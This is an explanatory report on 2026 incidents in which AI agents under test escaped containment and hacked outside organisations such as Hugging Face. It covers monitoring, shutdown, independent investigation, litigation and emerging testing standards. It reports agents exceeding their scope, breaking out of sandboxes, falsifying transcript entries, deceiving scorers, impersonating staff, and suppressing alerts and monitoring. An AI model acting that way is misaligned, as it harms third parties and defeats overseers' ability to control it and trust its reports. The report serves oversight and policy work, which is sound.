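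OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it then has another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the first alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 stored secrets. A full hour may be too long against agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face, so a tester also needs a system that can block dangerous actions or stop the run without waiting for a person. AISI promised monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

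### Stopping a whole class of tests

Responders need to be able to halt every run that shares a model, a task or a type of workload, because stopping one agent does not stop others that have learned from it. At OpenAI, agents in separate runs, and on different models, used the same discoveries. In August, OpenAI was developing company-wide tools to halt related runs together. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged did not respond, and its long-term goal was fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

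In July, AISI ended all its runs within an hour without such a tool. But it had 122 runs in total, while OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. A large developer also needs an up-to-date record of where each model is running, or the switch will miss some copies. OpenAI seems to have lacked such a record in July.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model at OpenAI found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

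This happened in training rather than in a capability test, but it involved the same kinds of controls. Detection had improved a great deal since July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. Shutdown had improved much less. It took two and a half hours, five times what the August rule allows for a severe alert, so the manual procedure did not make up for the failure of the automatic one.

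The Australian guidance advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. Testers could do this with harmless runs, measuring the time from the alert until the last process stops. They would have to repeat the test after changing the infrastructure, because the shutdown procedure may not cover newly added systems.

### What each organisation has done

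The three programmes are at different stages. The table separates measures the organisations described as in force from work they had not yet finished.

| Programme | In force | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Virtual machines and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads; monitoring of tool use in training and tests; 30-minute pause rule | Narrower network access across all research clusters; replacement of shared services; continuous automated attacks on its own defences; a switch for whole classes of tests |
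| AI Security Institute, October | Tighter internet controls; real-time monitoring; changes to the design of tests and their environments | Further security work after this first phase |
| Anthropic, July to September | Isolation and monitoring conditions for outside testers; prompts that list what is permitted | Wider continuous monitoring; better investigation tools; more rigorous checks on vendors |

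OpenAI's August plan lists finished and unfinished work under the same heading, "Changes made". High-risk code "is required" to run in virtual machines, but supporting services "are being isolated, restricted, or replaced". The class-wide switch is also listed there, although OpenAI was still developing it. A requirement may also be in force before every workload meets it. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not finished moving them to environments that met the new standard.

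The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the clearest account of keeping specific commitments. In August it committed to three changes before it would resume its highest-risk cyber tests: tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It said it could now resume "most" evaluation activity, which implies that some tests remained on hold.

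Two months later, AISI was again publishing results on very capable models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy. Unlike in July, the agents had no internet access.

Anthropic published its first response a week after starting its review, so most of it is intentions. The company had not yet expanded its continuous monitoring or tightened its checks on vendors, but it accepted that a vendor's environment needs the same hardening and monitoring as its own. In August it made part of this a requirement by setting conditions for outside testers. These conditions address the main failure in Irregular's tests, provided that somebody checks them before each run. OpenAI is also reconsidering its work with outside testers. Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without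 authorization* reports that OpenAI will review how it assesses requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test.

Another incident occurred in October, after all three organisations had announced changes. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. The agents did not get any private data. The test was an alignment evaluation, so restricting internet access only in hacking tests would not have covered it. The need for restrictions depends on whether an agent has tools and a network connection that it could use to harm somebody, whatever the test is meant to measure.

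Nearly all the evidence that the new controls work comes from the organisations that built them. The most useful evidence is from attempts to break them. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its own containment. These agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The escapes suggest that relying on a virtual machine alone is risky. The exercise was useful because OpenAI can repair the flaws it found, but it does not show how many remain.

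AISI had used models in a similar way before its incident. Its list of publications includes a case study, published on 7 July, in which frontier models searched its research platform for misconfigurations. Three weeks later, its agents were acting against real people through a connection AISI had opened on purpose. Automated attacks can find mistakes in a barrier, but people still have to decide whether the access they deliberately grant is safe.

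The changes have caused long delays. OpenAI first paused any use of its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then assessed the workloads one by one, moving safety and alignment work first. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and stopped training again for 11 days in late September. AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were on hold for about nine weeks. Long pauses harm safety as well as business if developers release models in the meantime without those test results.

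### Live, filtered or recorded internet

Testers who want an agent to use the web can give it live access, filtered live access, a recorded copy, or a simulation. Live access is the most realistic and the easiest to set up, but it exposes other people to the agent. A filter reduces that exposure and still lets the agent read current pages. A recording limits the agent to saved pages.

A web cache can serve only saved copies, or it can also fetch missing pages from the real site, which gives the agent indirect internet access. Before the incidents, OpenAI's web cache gave some workloads this kind of access, and in May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face. Under the August plan, high-risk workloads could use only a cached service that some of their tasks needed. Other workloads could fetch live pages if OpenAI approved it case by case.

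OpenAI went further in October. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. Instead, they can search and browse a large collection of web pages offline, which the company has indexed and cached. Removing web tasks altogether would have been simpler, but models have to practise finding information and using websites to do such work after release, so OpenAI paid to build an offline web that keeps some of the realism.

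Recordings are enough when an agent only needs documentation or a standard tool. But they cannot register an account, answer an email or respond to an attack in a way that nobody recorded. To find out whether an agent can deceive a software maintainer, testers need a simulated maintainer who replies. AISI and Anthropic used simulated tools for such experiments after their incidents. Simulations take more work than recordings, and a model may notice that the replies are artificial.

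There seems to be no published comparison of cyber scores with live, recorded and no internet access, so nobody can say how much a closed test understates a model's ability. Zero Energy provides only part of the answer, because the Astra models had perfect success rates that internet access could not have raised, although it might have saved the models time. A comparison would be more informative if the model solved a range only some of the time.

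Such a study is affordable. If a model succeeded in 30 per cent of runs with a recorded web and 50 per cent with live access, testers would need about 93 runs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 186 runs would cost roughly $80,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per solve on Zero Energy. Safety is a larger problem than cost, because at the rate in AISI's July test, about eight of the 93 live runs would include an out-of-scope action, though a better-behaved model or tighter monitoring could lower that number.

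Testers could start more safely by comparing recorded access with no access. If the recording made little difference, live access would probably add little for tasks that mainly require reading and downloading. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough, which could reduce the number of live runs in any later study.

The case for giving agents live internet access is weak for now, because its benefit to the measurement is unknown and the harm it can cause is well documented. AISI's staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A tester who wants a live connection should at least be able to name an ability that they could not measure with a recorded or simulated web.

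### Full physical separation

*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security experts think tests of the models with the strongest cyber abilities may need air-gapped environments, which have no network connection to anything outside. Without an outside connection, a model can't get out over the network indirectly through a service inside the environment, or directly through a misconfigured firewall.

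A test environment is hard to isolate completely because the model usually runs outside the sandbox and some connection has to carry text between the two. To remove that connection, testers would have to put the model and the specialised computers it needs inside the isolated environment. A developer can do this with its own model if it sets aside expensive hardware. An outside evaluator such as AISI would need a copy of the weights, which creates another place where somebody could steal them.

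Separation also slows the work down. Staff have to check every missing tool or software update before carrying it in. They also have to carry the logs out, and anyone monitoring the test has to be on site or use a system inside the air gap. This extra work is easier to manage for a few dozen runs than for the thousands in one of Irregular's typical jobs. An air gap also doesn't stop agents inside it from sharing information or tampering with a scorer, so the internal barriers are still necessary.

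A cheaper alternative is a separate group of machines with one narrow connection that carries only the model's text and the results of its commands. Unlike an air gap, this setup depends for its safety on the software at each end of the connection. But testers can inspect one connection much more thoroughly than a research system full of shared services, and an outside evaluator can use it without holding the weights. A full air gap makes most sense for a developer's riskiest runs, such as those with a helpful-only version of its strongest model, because these runs are few and the weights are already on site.

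## Who investigates a failed test and who answers for the harm

The organisation that runs a test holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. Outside investigators need its cooperation unless they can legally compel it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' records, on terms that gave the company a good deal of control. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and accused it of withholding information from the state.

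### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, the day they agreed terms with the company. OpenAI announced the inquiry the same day. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

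METR revised its report substantially after each return visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that discussed the attack without carrying out any of its steps. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. In total, METR studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

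METR's counts of about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack depend on how complete its data was. To check this, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, so the counts are unlikely to be far off. The finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked depends more on interpretation of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

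Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent summarised a malicious change proposed to Hugging Face's private code without making clear that it was malicious.

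METR did not catch Sol lying but is not confident it would have noticed. METR worries that its account of the agents' reasoning and deception may be too charitable. Giving part of the work to another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its systems.

### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' misuse of the package service in May and their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. For that period, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. One, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or whether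 the planned repairs would be effective.

METR could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, an account METR did not see before publication and did not check. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. METR kept the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, and to state at the top of the report whether the cuts mattered. METR wrote that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although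 METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100.

The researchers also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter criticised OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter did not blame METR, but wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. If companies refused, the commenter wrote, legislators should consider requiring them to submit to an inquiry after any severe enough incident.

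METR defends the exercise as "an excellent precedent" and describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. It also admits that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it still stands by its conclusions.

That admission supports the commenter's case, because even honest investigators have a reason to be gentle when they depend on invitations. But OpenAI's control did not stop METR from contradicting the company's July account of the agents' motive. The realistic alternative in the summer of 2026 was probably no outside inquiry.

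According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the research model because the company had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigation's scope also excluded three questions from METR's proposal: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

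Access to the model matters because Anthropic and AISI got some of their best evidence about Mythos 5 by recreating moments from its runs and changing the information it had. No outsider has been able to do this with OpenAI's research model. Restricting access to it was sensible, but OpenAI could in principle let investigators run it in a sealed environment with simulated tools.

### Records that the agents could falsify

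METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of its transcripts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's position that the tampering it observed never changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, though the two claims may cover different things.

METR's figure covers entries that were already false when the system recorded them, so the transcript doesn't match what the agent did. METR found no case in which an agent later changed an entry. If OpenAI is referring only to later changes, both statements can be true, because an unedited log can still contain a false result. If OpenAI means that its graders and monitors never receive false results, they must use a different record from the one METR received. METR guessed that a scorer checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like the ones METR had.

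In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about tampering considered deceiving the automated scorer, not people. But METR's evidence on tampering stops at 13 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to more of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but cannot rule this out.

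Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had reset. They showed roughly when a run began and ended but not when each action took place, so METR estimated those times. It checked its estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

Investigators can trust a transcript more when they can compare it with a record that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's logs were such a record for part of the attack. The company reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, which is consistent with METR's transcripts. Testers could create a similar check by recording network traffic on a separate machine.

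Agents can also target the monitoring system. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR had found no such case in the incidents it collected in the spring, but investigators can no longer assume that a lack of alerts means nothing happened.

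### Reviews of other tests

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI has been sharing its transcripts with METR for a review. Neither effort seems to have produced published findings by early December 2026. Anthropic and AISI studied the same transcripts of AISI's incident and published separately, which gives the public one cross-check. It is only a partial one because Anthropic made the model that did most of the damage.

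Much less is public about other developers. Google and Meta have each acknowledged intrusions by their models, but neither they nor xAI appear to have published a systematic review of past tests like Anthropic's. Anthropic did not know about any of its own cases until it searched for them, so a developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked.

### When the affected parties found out

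The table shows when people outside each test learned what had happened to them. The Anthropic row covers the three incidents the company found in July.

| Tester | Outsiders first affected | Tester found out | Affected parties told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face's production systems) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
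| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

The testers began telling the affected parties within about a week of discovering the incidents. For OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the delay came before anyone on the testers' side had noticed. A notification deadline that runs from discovery would therefore have made little difference to Hugging Face, and almost none to an organisation that a Claude model had broken into in April.

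Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was behind it, so it had to prepare for the attacker's possible return. OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without Anthropic's search. Using an outside vendor can add another delay, because the developer may learn of an intrusion only when the vendor reports it, as OpenAI did in one of the Irregular cases.

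### California's suit

State officials started pressing OpenAI for answers in August. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency, arguing that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe posed an "imminent risk" to their states, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August over its oversight and safeguards, as the state's Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

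California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance because it could endanger the public, institutions and critical infrastructure. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

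Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports this argument. As early as 13 May, an agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a file. The responders' decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue also counts against the company. Its defence is helped by the repairs it made before restarting the tests in July, and the argument in court may depend on whether those repairs were enough to justify the restart.

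In the complaint, Bonta also says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's August account did not include this number. It cannot be compared with Anthropic's four incidents without knowing what counts as a loss of control, since some of the 80 may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI. But Bonta also alleges attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, which would be more serious than most of the incidents already made public.

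*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If so, OpenAI gave the state less under subpoena than it voluntarily gave METR, which received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. One likely reason is that METR's terms let OpenAI control what became public, while anything OpenAI gives the state could become evidence against it.

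OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards, its technical and independent reports, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

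Pusateri is right that the problem is widespread. Johnson notes that organisations such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on prompts or other AI systems to control the models they test. But OpenAI may still have missed or ignored its own warnings, as alleged. The allegations remain unproven, and the independent report helps little on this point because OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

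### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Computer misuse law fits these cases less well, because its main offences require intent. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, writes that a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to break into another organisation's systems would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The law is less clear when an AI agent does so on its own. According to KQED, OpenAI's models were told to hack but were not told to leave the test environment.

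No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). These three lawyers think a prosecutor could use the provision of the Act that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet.

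The weakness of this theory is that the provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional, so a prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers. The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite do not fully solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after the manufacturer's remote software update caused unintended damage. In both cases somebody had deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them.

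AISI's test is somewhat closer to the precedents because the institute knowingly gave hacking agents open internet access. But it had authorised them to attack only the simulated networks.

A prosecutor would also struggle to treat a company as an accomplice of its own agents. As Just Security explains, secondary liability requires deliberate participation in a crime, so carelessness is not enough. In June, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order affects which cases prosecutors pursue but does not change what they have to prove, so Cohen and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

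British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access. It asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. The firm also predicts that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. It published this on 23 July, two days before agents in a British government test began acting against real people.

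Victims may have an easier route through the civil courts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets people sue over damage or loss, but they must first prove a violation of the Act, which raises the problem of intent again. In a negligence claim, they would argue that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that foreseeability may be easier to argue if such incidents become more frequent. In the Irregular cases, a court might also have to divide the blame between the vendor that left the network open and the developer that wrote the prompt and ran the model.

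Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards before acting on it, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and the people who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It could also help investigators work out why a test went ahead. But it would count against a company that recorded a warning and carried on, and a plaintiff could already use OpenAI's published account of 27 June in that way.

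## Who should set security standards for tests

Courts and investigators can judge a tester's precautions more easily if a written standard already exists. Developers, industry bodies and governments have begun to write such standards, but nearly all the detailed advice is voluntary. The main proposals for binding rules in the United States mostly concern whether a model is safe to release, not whether it is safe to test.

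### Developers, vendors and industry bodies

For now, developers largely set their own rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in the first edition of that study used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A company has to run dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so each policy commits its company to risky tests. The company decides how to secure those tests and can rewrite the policy.

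OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their rules since July, and Anthropic's conditions also cover outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A developer can impose such conditions by contract within weeks, much faster than a legislature could act, and can enforce them by switching to another firm. But the conditions only work if the developer checks that they are met, and none of Irregular's large customers publicly reported the open connection before Anthropic's search. Irregular says that it lost no clients afterwards, so the commercial penalty for the mistake seems to have been small.

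Companies also work out common practices through industry bodies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging ways of running dangerous capability tests. The Forum presents it as a field-wide perspective, not as an account of what any one company does, so an outsider cannot use it to show that a particular company broke a promise. The Forum may still be a good place to settle technical details, because developers know their own infrastructure best.

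### Guidance from Britain and Australia

In September, the British prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October. The institute writes that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. In *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, Daws (2026) describes the paper as technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

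The paper is not binding, and AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", although it hopes that the practices it develops with industry could later inform formal standards. It would also struggle to impose requirements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel companies even to share their models with it.

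*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance from November, deals more directly with the test environment. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests, including tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. The directorate advises them to start with threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse each of its tools, permissions and network connections. At AISI, this might have led staff to ask what else an agent could do with a connection meant for downloading tools. However, organisations do not have to follow the guidance.

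### Ten practices from American agencies

The US government's centre for evaluating advanced AI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2026 it changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses the new name, but some writers still use the old one.

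In October the centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

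The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, which helps with cases like AISI's, where the prompt contained no rules about using the internet but the agents plainly went beyond their task. The definition also covers an agent that exploits an accidental misconfiguration, so a developer could not leave a case like those at Irregular off its list of incidents by calling it an operational failure.

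The definition excludes actions that the operator ordered. It would probably exclude Mythos Preview's escape from its sandbox in the spring, because a simulated user had told it to get out, but it might cover the model's unrequested posts about the exploit.

The agencies also define a near-miss as a case in which no control incident happens but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under this definition, an open internet connection could be a near-miss even if no agent has used it. If somebody had noticed Irregular's open connection in January and recorded it as a near-miss, the testers could have closed it before most of the harm occurred.

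Several of the practices match what went wrong in the summer:

- Testers should use infrastructure only once where possible and limit agents to the intended channels of communication. OpenAI's agents left notes for later agents in a service that outlived their runs.
- Agents should get instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task. The prompts in Irregular's tests did not list the systems in scope.
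- Testers should restrict network access, with a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and route the rest through a monitored gateway.
- Organisations should have a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify.

The words "where possible" are a weak point in the advice on network access. A tester who believes that only the open internet is realistic enough could decide that an approved list is not possible, and AISI might have reasoned this way before July. A stricter version would require someone outside the team to approve each exception.

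The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They say testers should use AI for this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. This limit is sensible because an agent looking for holes in a sandbox may find one that leads to someone else's computer. The agencies have not yet set a common way to score the severity of incidents and leave this for future work, so for now each organisation has to decide for itself which incidents are serious.

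### The international network

Nine countries and the European Union have joined their institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes both AISI and the American centre. The network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026, when most of the incidents became known. It is for independent evaluators, and most of it is about how to get a sound measurement.

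The guidance does not cover how to secure an agent in a test, since it explicitly excludes agent evaluations and sandbox configuration. It refers readers to other documents, including a NIST text on automated benchmarks, which was open for public comment as a draft in February, according to NIST (2026). In July, the network still linked to the initial draft.

The network advises evaluators to switch off internet access where it is not essential and to sandbox environments carefully, but it recommends these steps to prevent cheating, such as a model looking up a benchmark's answers online. The same steps protect outsiders, but an evaluator thinking only about cheating may leave the connection open when the answers are not online. The network also asks evaluators to justify switching off a model's safeguards by the objective of the evaluation, but not to weigh that objective against the risk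 to other people.

This guidance is voluntary, and nobody checks whether evaluators follow it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will focus particularly on agents in their next guidance. An international text would be useful because these tests easily cross borders. American developers used an Israeli vendor, and a British institute ran American models that contacted strangers online. If each country writes its own rules, a vendor with customers in several countries may have to satisfy all of them or may look for the loosest.

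### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act.

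That protection is for the model. Protecting outsiders from a model under test would more naturally fall under the developer's broader duty to reduce systemic risks, but those are large-scale risks, and a break-in at one small company might not qualify. These duties fall on developers, so they do not directly bind a vendor like Irregular or a government institute like AISI.

The code also affects the test environment through its rules on the quality of evaluations. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects only the ability being tested. An agent that takes the answer from another company's server makes the score invalid, so a developer needs containment to meet this requirement.

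Reproducibility favours closed environments, because live websites change. External validity, which means that the result also holds in real conditions, can instead push testers towards live internet access and realistic company names. The code's requirement to match the effort of likely misusers adds to that pressure. A standard for test security would have to specify which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

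### The White House: a classified framework and a voluntary accord

In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing the cyber capabilities of new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies are building classified benchmarks. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to their first trusted partners.

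The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains any rules for securing the tests or whether the government would disclose an incident during one. The government could publish any rules for isolating a test without revealing the tasks themselves, which it has reason to keep secret because a public list would help people train models to pass or fail them on purpose.

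The Federation's main criticism is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. However, they depend on government agencies, so they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than a company.

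The White House also has a separate accord with the leading companies. Semafor's report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. On 3 December, the heads of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

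This is quick, but the companies are to hire auditors before the standards are due. An auditor without a standard can report what a company does but has little basis for calling it inadequate. The companies also choose the auditors, who may want to be hired again. Such an auditor could still check simple facts, such as whether forbidden connections from inside a sandbox fail, but would find it harder to tell a client that a test should not go ahead.

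### Three bills in Congress

Congress could make rules binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main controls on developers |
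|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards; power to block release; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

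Hashim and colleagues mention no specific rule for the security of the test environment in their comparison of the bills. The bills could still change how many test environments exist. Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, outside organisations would do the verifying, and each one that runs hacking tests would need a secure place to run them. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside a company and could use its systems. The model would not have to be sent elsewhere, but the evaluators would rely on the company's sandbox and should inspect it first.

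The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act may do the most for test security. A developer that has to pay when its model attacks a third party has a reason to check the network before each run, whichever controls it chooses. The rule would matter less to a developer that expects victims not to find out, and some victims in Anthropic's cases had not noticed anything. Liability would therefore work best alongside a duty to report incidents.

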